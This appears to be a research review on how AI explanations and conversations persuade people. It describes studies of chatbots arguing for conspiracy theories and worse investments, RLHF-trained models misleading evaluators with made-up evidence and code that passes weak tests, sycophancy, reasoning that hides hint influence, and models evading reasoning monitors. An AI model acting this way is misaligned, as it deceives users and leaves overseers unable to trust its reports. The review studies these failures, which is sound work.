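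Suppose a right answer is worth 10 points to someone, the AI is right 80% of the time, and checking would catch and fix half of its errors. Checking then raises the chance of a right answer from 80% to 90%. That gain is worth 1 point on average, so checking is worthwhile only if the effort saved by skipping it is worth less than 1 point. If the AI is right 96% of the time, the same check is worth only 0.2 points. As the AI improves, it becomes more sensible to stop checking, and its remaining errors become more likely to get through.

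Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, who tried to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but an explanation that draws a line from the entrance to the exit takes seconds to check. With hard mazes, such explanations reduced overreliance, though they helped less when they were harder to check. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more by being right.

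The maze is an unusually favourable case for explanations, because anyone can see whether a line crosses a wall. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a contrasting earlier experiment in which an AI summarized a passage and explained its summary. Working through the explanation was as hard as reading the passage, and people accepted the AI's answer.

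Explanations can help people reject wrong AI advice when they inspect images. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) tested heatmaps, which highlight the part of an image that influenced the AI. In an experiment with non-experts, people overruled 65.8% of the AI's wrong predictions when they saw only its quality scores and 79.1% when they also saw heatmaps. They followed 92.9% of its accurate scores without heatmaps and 95.2% with them. The difference between how often they followed accurate and wrong advice therefore rose from 59 to 74 percentage points. A heatmap shows an inspector where to look, and a glance at that spot may be enough to tell whether the AI is right.

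The effort of checking also helps explain several of the failures. The explanations of students' grades and people's incomes gave participants little to check, because they already had the facts in a table and reading the explanation could not reveal what had happened to a particular student. At MIT Solve, the rationale had no significant effect when it cited objective criteria, but it swayed screeners when it cited subjective ones, which can't be checked quickly. A doctor can compare a description of a lesion's border or colour with the image and with past patients, while a layperson may not know what the words refer to. Radiologists given the ranked list had to assess five diagnoses, which takes more work than following one line of reasoning.

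But people followed the AI more often when Marusich and colleagues added neutral explanations, and laypeople made more mistakes when wrong diagnoses came with reasons. These people seem to have treated the explanations as evidence that the answer was right, since explanations they ignored would have had no effect. The theory of persuasion by supplied interpretations can account for this, because readers who cannot check a story against new facts can still notice that it fits the facts they already have. A full account of reliance probably needs both this theory and the difficulty of checking explanations, and none of these experiments separates the two.

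People may also misjudge the value of an explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as loan officers who used an AI's predictions to decide on real $10,000 loans. When their bonuses depended on repayment, participants sought out the predictions but avoided the explanations, which could reveal that the AI penalized women and non-White borrowers. They avoided the explanations less when Chan described them as purely financial, which suggests they did not want to know about the discrimination. In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations that, combined with information they already had, would have made their decisions more accurate. Making an explanation easy to check therefore helps only if people choose to look at it.

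## Conversations that argue for a false account

In most of the experiments on reliance, the explanation was a fixed text that people could accept or reject but not question. A chatbot user can ask for evidence, raise an objection or describe what they already believe, and the system replies to what they said.

Conversation gives a persuader several advantages over a single text. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, whether a false story succeeds depends on the receiver's prior and default interpretation. The writer of a fixed text has to guess these, but people often reveal them in conversation. An objection usually points to a fact that fits the story badly, and the persuader can then extend the story to cover it, as the assistant did in the vaccine example. A longer story contains more claims that could be wrong, but checking them all takes more work.

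### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues report three preregistered experiments with 2,724 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100%. The researchers kept only those who answered between 25% and 75%. GPT-4o then argued for the theory with half of them and against it with the other half. Participants could send up to ten messages before rating the theory again.

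Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o that lacked most of its safeguards and had instructions allowing it to invent evidence. Belief in the theory rose by 13.7 points when the AI argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against it. The two effects did not differ significantly in size.

One participant was 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The AI's first message cited supposedly classified documents and laboratory findings of barium, aluminium and strontium in the air. When the participant said that this seemed to affect more than behaviour, the AI described the public's lack of consent and harm to health and ecosystems. By the end the participant was 99% sure and wrote that people needed to stand up to those in power.

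The average changes in belief were similar, but large changes were more common in the direction of doubt. Of those who heard the case against a theory, 16% moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8% of those who heard the case for one. Arguing for a theory more often produced a small rise in belief.

The researchers assigned people at random, so the gap of almost 26 points between the two groups must come from what the AI argued. It is less certain that the two effects are equally strong, because no group had a neutral conversation. If discussing a theory and rating it again tends to raise or lower belief by itself, that would add to one effect and subtract from the other.

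People who start near 50% are also easy to move. Under Schwartzstein and Sunderam's limit, belief can rise from 49% to 99% if the default interpretation gives the known facts a probability of about one half or less. For someone to go from 5% to 99%, that probability would have to be about 5% or less. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about people who firmly reject a theory.

The conversations also affected beliefs that nobody had discussed. Participants answered a standard 15-item questionnaire on conspiracy beliefs before and after talking with the AI. Their scores rose when the AI had argued for their chosen theory and fell when it had argued against it.

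### More trust after a misleading conversation

Participants rated their agreement with the statement "I generally trust AI technologies like ChatGPT" on a seven-point scale. In Study 1, agreement rose by 0.51 points after the AI argued for a conspiracy theory and by 0.37 after it argued against one. Participants also thought the AI arguing for the theory made stronger arguments, offered more new information and was more collaborative. They considered both versions about equally unbiased.

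The difference in trust is small, and people gave these ratings before they learned that the AI had misled them. The difference may partly exist because people like being agreed with, since participants had chosen theories they found at least somewhat credible. Even so, a misleading conversation did not make people warier of AI. Their trust in AI beforehand did not consistently affect how much the AI changed their beliefs.

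Study 2 repeated the experiment with the standard GPT-4o and got similar results. The model argued for conspiracy theories just as readily, and people again trusted AI more afterward. However, the researchers had instructed it to persuade, so the experiments show what can happen when someone sets up an AI system to mislead people, but not how often an assistant would promote a conspiracy theory in response to an ordinary question. The researchers also tested only GPT-4o, so newer models may respond differently to the same instructions.

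Everyone who had heard the case for a theory then received a correction. It lowered belief by 17.7 points in Study 1 (test statistic 19.2) and by 14.6 points in Study 2. This left belief 5.8 points lower in Study 1 and 3.2 points lower in Study 2 than before participants heard the case.

The conditions for this correction were unusually good. It came within minutes, participants had to confirm they understood that some of the AI's statements were false, and the AI that corrected them could read the whole earlier conversation. Some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Costello and colleagues did not ask them again later, so the false belief could have returned.

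### Misleading people with true facts

In Study 3, the researchers told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it took. This greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories but had little effect on its ability to argue against them. A separate AI system with web access scored the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100.

| Study | Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | Average accuracy of claims (for / against) |
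|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1,092 people) | Most safeguards missing | +13.7 | −12.1 | 70 / 79 |
| 2 (814 people) | Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 77 / 89 |
| 3 (818 people) | Standard, told to be accurate | +4.8 | −11.2 | 90 / 91 |

The AI failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was instructed to. It often started making the case and then turned against the theory as it set out the facts. These conversations lowered belief by an average of 14.4 points, which accounts for part of the reduction.

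In the other 85%, the AI must have raised belief by about 8 points to give the overall average (0.854 × 8.1 − 0.146 × 14.4 ≈ 4.8). Costello and colleagues write that the accuracy instruction made these conversations 67% less effective than in Study 2 and 58% less effective than in Study 1, but these percentages appear to be the share of the effect that remained. A rise of 8 points is about 67% of the effect in Study 2 and 58% of the effect in Study 1. The effect was also larger in Study 1, so the reduction from Study 1 should be the larger of the two. If so, an AI that sticks to accurate claims and goes along with the request is still about two-thirds as effective at promoting a conspiracy theory as the AI in Study 2.

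Psychologists call the use of true statements to mislead "paltering". A persuader can stress suggestive facts, leave out context, or put two true statements side by side so that they seem connected. The freeze-drying story partly works this way. A fact-checker checking such an argument sentence by sentence may find nothing to correct. The persuader in Wojtowicz's analysis also never lies and only chooses which facts to mention.

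In all three studies, most of the AI's claims were accurate in the conversations where it argued for a conspiracy theory. Costello and colleagues found that belief still rose in the most accurate quarter of these conversations, by 13.4 points in Study 1, 9.7 in Study 2 and 8.2 in Study 3. The researchers had not assigned accuracy at random, so the most accurate conversations may have covered theories with more true facts in their favour.

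### Political arguments packed with claims

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. Across three experiments, 42,357 people took part. The paper's figure of 76,977 participants counts people once for each experiment they took part in. These UK adults discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

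Many of these positions are on questions with no right answer, so a change of opinion is not in itself a mistake. The experiments are still relevant because they show what makes a conversation persuasive and how accurate the persuasive ones were.

A 200-word message from GPT-4o changed opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model changed them by 2.9 points more. With GPT-4.5, a larger model, the message changed opinions by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.6 points more. Some of this advantage may come from the amount of material, because the conversations averaged nine minutes and had room for far more than 200 words. But Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, describes research in which in-depth conversations worked no better than a single basic argument.

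Tailoring conversations with information collected in advance added only 0.4 points on average. In these conversations, the model received the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and sometimes also their age, gender and political views. But participants could still reveal their views during the other conversations, so the result does not rule out a benefit from responding to what people say.

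Hackenburg and colleagues also compared eight sets of instructions. Telling the model to present many facts and pieces of evidence worked best, changing opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling was less effective than the focus on facts, but here it meant sharing personal experiences and building compelling narratives. The comparison therefore does not test Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, which concerns new causal accounts of facts people already know.

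Instructions that led a model to make more checkable claims also tended to make it more persuasive. Each extra claim went with a further change of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions. The amount of information is therefore the best single explanation for why some conditions worked better than others. But the researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims. Conversations with more claims may also be longer or sound more expert, and either could contribute to the effect.

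Claims became less accurate as the AI became more persuasive. Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the AI changed opinions by 15.9 points on average, and 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

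This does not mean that false claims persuade people better than true ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. That was a weak test, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the experiments, inaccurate claims had no extra effect once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The UK's AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model making many claims may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker material.

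This idea could also explain why accuracy mattered more in the conspiracy experiments. Plenty of true facts support each side of an argument about public sector pay, but far fewer can be used to argue that the moon landing was a hoax, so a ban on false claims leaves a persuader arguing for the hoax with less to say.

### Recommending the worse investment

People often ask for advice on a specific choice, where a persuasive argument can cost them money. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, designed a choice with a clear right answer that is hard to spot. Participants first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that followed the same invented share index but charged different fees. Fund A took 2 units from each investment and 9% of the final value, and fund B took 6 units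 and 3%. For an investor who puts in x units each period, the final values are

- Fund A: (x − 2) × 0.91 × growth
- Fund B: (x − 6) × 0.97 × growth

The growth term is the same for both funds, so it can't affect which is better. Someone who invests 45 units gets 39.1 × growth from A and 37.8 × growth from B, so A is better. At 100 units, B is better, because it returns 91.2 × growth and A returns 89.2 × growth. The better choice changes from A to B at about 67 units. For any other amount, one fund is worse whatever happens to the index, and economists call that fund "dominated".

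Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund. Other investors could consult a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini or a human adviser. The researchers randomly assigned each adviser a fund to promote, and human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose it.

| Source of advice | Investors choosing the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Investors choosing the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
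|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Person without financial training as a requirement | 80% | 49% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82% | 38% |

The chatbot influenced investors significantly more than the lay advisers did, in both directions. Its advantage over professionals was smaller. It was also less certain, partly because only 200 investors talked to a professional. When the researchers asked GPT-5 mini to identify the better fund without telling it which one to promote, it was right 99% of the time, so the bad advice came from the instruction to promote a fund, not from an inability to tell which was better.

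Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, who represented the bank, would receive a bonus depending on their choice, but not which choice would earn it. This warning made no significant difference, which is consistent with Barron and Fries's finding that telling investors about an adviser's conflict of interest did not significantly reduce their errors.

The chatbot misled many people even in a group that usually chose correctly without help. Among people who had invested enough to make fund B the better choice, 88% chose it without advice, but only 48% did when the chatbot promoted fund A. Greubel and colleagues suggest that many people simply choose the fund with the lower percentage fee, which happens to be the right choice for this group. People who follow such a rule may not know how to respond when a chatbot argues that the other fee matters more.

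Investors could send up to ten messages but most often sent just one, which made many of the conversations close to a single explanation. Investors did not write significantly more to the chatbot than to human advisers, so longer exchanges do not explain the chatbot's advantage.

Greubel and colleagues looked for other reasons for the chatbot's lead by having GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each adviser's side of the conversation was. The chatbot averaged 6.2 out of 9 and the human advisers 4.7. Adjusting for these ratings reduced the chatbot's lead from 12.2 percentage points to 2.2, but the lead was 6.3 points when the analysis also included measures of language style. The drop supports the idea that the chatbot argued better, but GPT-5 mini was rating its own writing and may give its own style higher ratings.

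### Wrong answers in a quiz

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, also compared AI with paid human persuaders. They asked people to answer ten two-option questions, including trivia and forecasts. Some took the quiz alone, and others chatted with a person or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer the persuader had argued for.

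People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the questions right. When a persuader argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 82% if the persuader was Claude and 78% if it was a person. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 55% with Claude and 62% with a person. In a follow-up with different questions, DeepSeek v3 lowered accuracy from 75% to 58% when it argued for wrong answers.

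Claude began the quiz about 13 percentage points more persuasive than people and lost about one point with each question. The decline came mainly from questions where it argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had remained at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference.

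People can therefore learn to distrust a persuasive AI if they catch it arguing for something they know is wrong. Participants in the conspiracy experiments were unsure about the theory from the start and had less chance to notice when the AI was wrong, which may be why their trust rose. The quiz also made learning unusually easy, because quiz takers knew that their partner might be unhelpful and about half of its arguments were for wrong answers. People who use an assistant that is usually right have far fewer errors to learn from.

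Liu and colleagues looked for an explanation in the wording. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with about 14 for people. Claude also used more words that express complete certainty, such as "totally", and persuaders who used more of these words were more successful. These words may only reflect some other difference in style. DeepSeek used them even more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall.

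### Facts, inventions and interpretations

The AI persuaders in these experiments could tell people true facts they didn't know, invent facts, or offer a new interpretation of facts they already knew. Model persuasion covers only new interpretations, and none of the experiments measures their effect separately.

In the first two conspiracy studies, the AI could invent facts, present unfamiliar true ones, and offer new interpretations. In Study 3, an instruction to be accurate removed most of the invented facts, but the AI could still use the other two methods. Someone who learns that a government hid a past programme has received new data and may be right to become a little more suspicious.

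Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims, which makes the role of information easier to see than the role of interpretation. Two conversations can contain the same ten facts while only one explains how they are connected, and a count of claims will largely miss that difference. Their finding that information drives persuasion is therefore compatible with the idea that facts persuade people mainly when a story links them.

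The investment experiment comes closest to model persuasion. Investors and chatbots had the same list of fees, and 91% of the chatbots' conversations referred to the fees, so much of the persuasion must have been telling investors how to weigh numbers they could already see. But a chatbot that promoted the worse fund may also have made false calculations, which would count as invented facts. A clear recommendation could also have had an effect without reasons, as the "true" and "false" labels did in Danry and colleagues' headline experiment.

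To separate these influences, an experiment would have to give everyone the same facts and recommendation and change only the account that connects them. Barron and Fries did something similar when they showed investors the same claim with and without supporting numbers, and on average the numbers made no difference. None of these experiments made that comparison with the fluent, responsive explanations that a language model can write.

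## How training and agreement with users produce misleading explanations

The chatbots that argued for conspiracy theories and bad investments were told to persuade. A language model can also give convincing reasons for false claims without being asked, because of how developers train it and how it responds to what users already believe.

### Training on approval

Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in the later stages of training. People rate or compare a language model's answers, and a reward model learns to predict their judgements. The developers then adjust the language model to earn higher predicted ratings. This rewards answers that convince the raters. Raters will usually favour the right answer when they can check it easily, but when checking is hard, a model can also earn approval by defending wrong answers more convincingly.

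Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. A small model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Human evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Another model wrote programs, which computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to test. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

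For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' replies.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
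| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

Before RLHF, the question-answering model often defended wrong answers badly, for example by starting to argue for one option and ending with the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence, including statistics, was more believable. The programming model, after RLHF, wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests that evaluators tended to write. One program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's.

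It is doubtful how far these results apply to ordinary training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) found that the code cut each story to about 480 tokens during training, and estimates that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model was given none of the story. Training could therefore make the model's answers more plausible but had almost no way to make them more accurate.

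Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and prompted it to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the stories again, the newer model did little better than chance, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluations. The original researchers told them that they had limited the information deliberately, because real raters often cannot check everything.

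The experiment still shows what approval training can do when neither the model nor the reward has access to the truth, but not how often normal training comes close to that condition. Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in shopping assistants built on small Llama models. In its main example, when the assistant had no information about whether the cheapest product had the feature a customer wanted, it claimed that the product did in 20.9% of cases before training for user satisfaction and 84.5% afterwards. When the assistant had information that the feature was missing, false claims that the product had it rose from 11.8% to 67.9% of cases.

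The probabilities the model assigned to possible answers suggested that it could still tell true claims from false ones, but what it told customers depended less on whether a claim was true. Commercial developers train for more than immediate satisfaction, so these rates are a poor guide to current products.

### Why approval can favour agreement

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on preferences makes it worse. In an idealized version of RLHF, the trained model gives response y to prompt x with probability

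π*(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

- π_base(y | x) is the probability of the response before this training.
- r(x, y) is its reward.
- β is how strongly training favours high rewards.
- Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

A small preference in the ratings can lead to a large difference in a model's behaviour, in either direction. Suppose a model initially agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4. If agreeing responses always earn one more unit of reward than correcting ones, training with β = 1 multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7, so the model then agrees 40% of the time. With β = 2, it agrees 65% of the time. If correcting responses earn one more unit instead, training with β = 1 reduces agreement to 8%.

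Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models score agreement or correction higher when a user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question. For each question, they scored 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. Correction earned a higher average score on most questions, but agreement scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of them. When the researchers generated several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, the answers became more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others.

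Raters may prefer agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse when people rate responses to their own prompts, as chatbot users do when they give feedback. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has produced misleading behaviour in commercial systems. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts.

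Training a model to be friendly can also make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, found that warmer versions of several models were 7.4 percentage points more likely to answer incorrectly. The tests covered general facts, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

### Reasons that leave out what changed the answer

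An explanation that leaves out what influenced the model can also mislead, even if the answer is right or every statement in the explanation is true. Researchers test for this by adding a misleading hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours a particular option. If the model then chooses that option, they check whether its explanation mentions the hint.

Reasoning models write a long "thinking" text before the answer that the user sees, so researchers can check both. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which 12 openly available reasoning models chose a wrong option that a hint had suggested.

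| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The answers gave no sign of the hint in 67% of cases. The share of cases in which only the thinking mentioned the hint ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Models acknowledged following a professor most often and acknowledged using leaked or unauthorized information less often.

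*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a companion paper on the same models, used AI judges to assess whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest rate, but in 92.5% of the cases where it followed a hint, the hint appeared in its thinking and not in its answer. In an earlier test by Chen and colleagues (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

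The exact rates depend on the method. The comparison of thinking and answers relied on keywords such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can appear for other reasons, especially in a long text. Young also counted every wrong answer that matched the hint, though the hint may not have caused all of them. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes the more basic objection that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Every explanation leaves something out, and an incomplete one may still describe steps the model used.

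Even so, an omission can mislead a user about how much evidence there is. Suppose a patient initially thinks a diagnosis is 50% likely, and a doctor who is right 80% of the time in such cases supports it. The patient should now be 80% sure. If an equally reliable second adviser independently agrees, the figure should rise to 94%. But if an AI assistant agrees only because the patient mentioned the doctor's opinion, the figure should stay at 80%.

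The patient cannot tell these situations apart if the assistant gives only medical reasons. In Young's data, 41% of the answers that followed a professor's suggestion did not mention the professor.

### Evidence chosen to fit the user's theory

In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, the persuader looks for an interpretation that fits the data. A sycophantic assistant can instead start with the user's interpretation and supply data that fit it.

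Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested this with a classic puzzle from psychology. They showed 557 people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to guess the rule behind the sequence and rate their confidence. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then gave them another sequence, and they guessed again, for three rounds. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people often guess something narrower, such as "even numbers that go up by two".

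The sequence 8-10-12 fits both rules, but it looks like strong evidence for the narrower one. If the numbers run from 1 to 20, there are 1,000 possible sequences of three even numbers, counting those with repeats, and only eight go up by two each time. If the chatbot picked at random from the sequences that fit the true rule, 8-10-12 would be 125 times as likely under the narrower rule as under the broader one. But if it picked 8-10-12 because the person had just guessed "up by two", the sequence is no evidence for either rule.

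| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot with no instruction had about the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Few people found the rule, but on average they became more confident. Five times as many people found it when given random sequences. Most people in that group still failed, but their confidence fell sharply. More of that group also left before giving a final rating (16%, compared with 2% in the confirming group), so the confidence figures are less reliable.

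A fifth chatbot had instructions to praise people and make them feel intelligent. Of its users, 11.8% found the rule, so flattery alone does not seem to explain the default chatbot's poor result. The choice of examples is a more likely cause. The default chatbot may have treated a guess as a request for a matching example, which would be helpful in many other conversations.

Batista and Griffiths also show mathematically why such examples teach people nothing on average. If d₀ is what a user has already seen, h a possible rule and d₁ the chatbot's example, then

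E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

Here E is the average over many users who state theories in proportion to how strongly they believe them. The chatbot draws each example from what the stated theory predicts. Average belief in each rule stays the same, but a user who repeatedly discusses the same theory with the chatbot becomes more and more certain of it, whether it is right or wrong.

### How a rational user can spiral

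In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) developed a related model for longer conversations to explain cases in which people came to hold outlandish beliefs after talking at length with a chatbot. The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 such cases, though one cannot tell from a collection of cases how common they are or what caused them.

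In the model, a user is unsure whether vaccines are dangerous or safe. Vaccines are in fact safe. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices one of the two views, choosing each with a probability equal to her current belief in it.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each fact points towards danger with probability 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe.
3. The chatbot replies. With probability π it is sycophantic and makes whatever claim best supports the view she voiced, even a false one. Otherwise, it reports one of the two facts at random.
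4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot always picks its facts impartially.

A reply that points towards danger is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe (3/5 divided by 2/5), so it multiplies her odds that they are dangerous by 1.5. A reply that points towards safety divides those odds by 1.5. If she starts from even odds, one alarming reply raises her belief in danger to 60%, and a second raises it to 69%. She passes 99% once she has had 12 more alarming replies than reassuring ones, because her odds are then 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1.

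This is unlikely with an impartial chatbot, because only 40% of its replies are alarming. If the chatbot is instead sycophantic 60% of the time, and p is the probability she assigns to vaccines being dangerous, the chance of an alarming reply is 0.6 × p + 0.4 × 0.4. The 60% figure is within the range of 50% to 70% that Chandra and colleagues take from earlier tests of leading models.

| Alarming replies minus reassuring ones | Belief that vaccines are dangerous | Chance that the next reply is alarming: impartial chatbot | Chance that the next reply is alarming: 60% sycophantic |
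|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 46% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| 2 | 69% | 40% | 58% |
| 5 | 88% | 40% | 69% |
| 12 | 99% | 40% | 76% |

At first, the replies still lean slightly towards the truth. Once she is more than about 57% confident that vaccines are dangerous, the next reply is more likely to strengthen that belief than weaken it, and a single alarming reply is enough to take her past that point. The chatbot in this model supports whatever view the user expresses, whether for or against vaccines, so the same process can make another user confident of the truth.

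Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the simulated user became at least 99% sure of a false view. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot but happened in half of conversations with a fully sycophantic one. A chatbot that made false claims at random misled fewer users than one that made them to support the user's view.

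Stopping the chatbot from making false claims reduced the problem but did not remove it. When a user says vaccines are dangerous, a sycophantic chatbot restricted to true facts can still support her unless both of the facts it can choose from are reassuring. Each fact has a 60% chance of being reassuring, so both are reassuring 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). The chatbot can therefore give a true but alarming reply 64% of the time, compared with 40% if it picked a fact at random.

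Warning the user also helped only partly. The researchers simulated a user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and used its replies to estimate how often it was. This user became suspicious of a highly sycophantic chatbot, but a moderately sycophantic one could still mislead her. A chatbot restricted to true facts misled her more than one that could make things up, probably because its bias was harder to notice.

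Real people may be safer than the simulated user because they can talk to friends or read other sources, which she never does. They may also recognize when a chatbot repeats an argument, whereas she treats every reply as new evidence. But they could be more vulnerable, because few people update their beliefs as carefully as she does or keep track of a chatbot's bias over 100 replies. The simulations therefore show that a spiral can happen without careless thinking, but they cannot predict how many people will experience one.

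### What developers measure and change

As one remedy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a user's false belief, and they derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement. In the earlier example, where agreement earned one extra unit of reward, the penalty is one unit and the rate of agreement stays at 20%. They have not tested it in a full training run. The penalty also requires reliably detecting agreement, which is difficult when users only hint at what they believe. A model trained against an unreliable detector might learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

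Developers now include sycophancy in the safety tests they publish with new models. In 2026 Anthropic reported that sycophancy had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing, had become slightly more common. A test for agreement with false statements may miss the problem in the number puzzle, where a chatbot can mislead people with valid examples.

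To prevent unfaithful explanations, developers try to keep a model's written reasoning informative. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 refers to a practice of not training on this reasoning. Rewarding reasoning that looks good could cause the same problem as rewarding answers that look good. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks how often the model's reasoning discusses how the model will be graded or rewarded, which could be a sign that the model is trying to earn a good grade rather than help the user.

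OpenAI also found that Astra models could evade monitoring of their reasoning, mostly in tests where they were told to. The system card states that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

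## What the theory predicts when a few AI systems interpret the world for many people

When many people get their explanations from a handful of AI systems, one misleading story can reach all of them. A narrator is an AI system that supplies interpretations to many people. Schwartzstein and Sunderam wrote about human persuaders, such as brokers, lawyers and politicians. The results they proved about rival persuaders and mixed audiences could also apply to narrators, but this is an inference, and it holds only if AI systems and their users behave roughly as the theory assumes.

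### One narrator

A persuader with no rivals can raise a belief to at most the receiver's prior divided by the fit of the default interpretation. Audience size doesn't change this limit, but it does affect the total effect. If a thousand independent advisers mislead their clients in different directions, many of the errors cancel out across the population, whereas the errors caused by a single narrator with a fixed aim would all point the same way.

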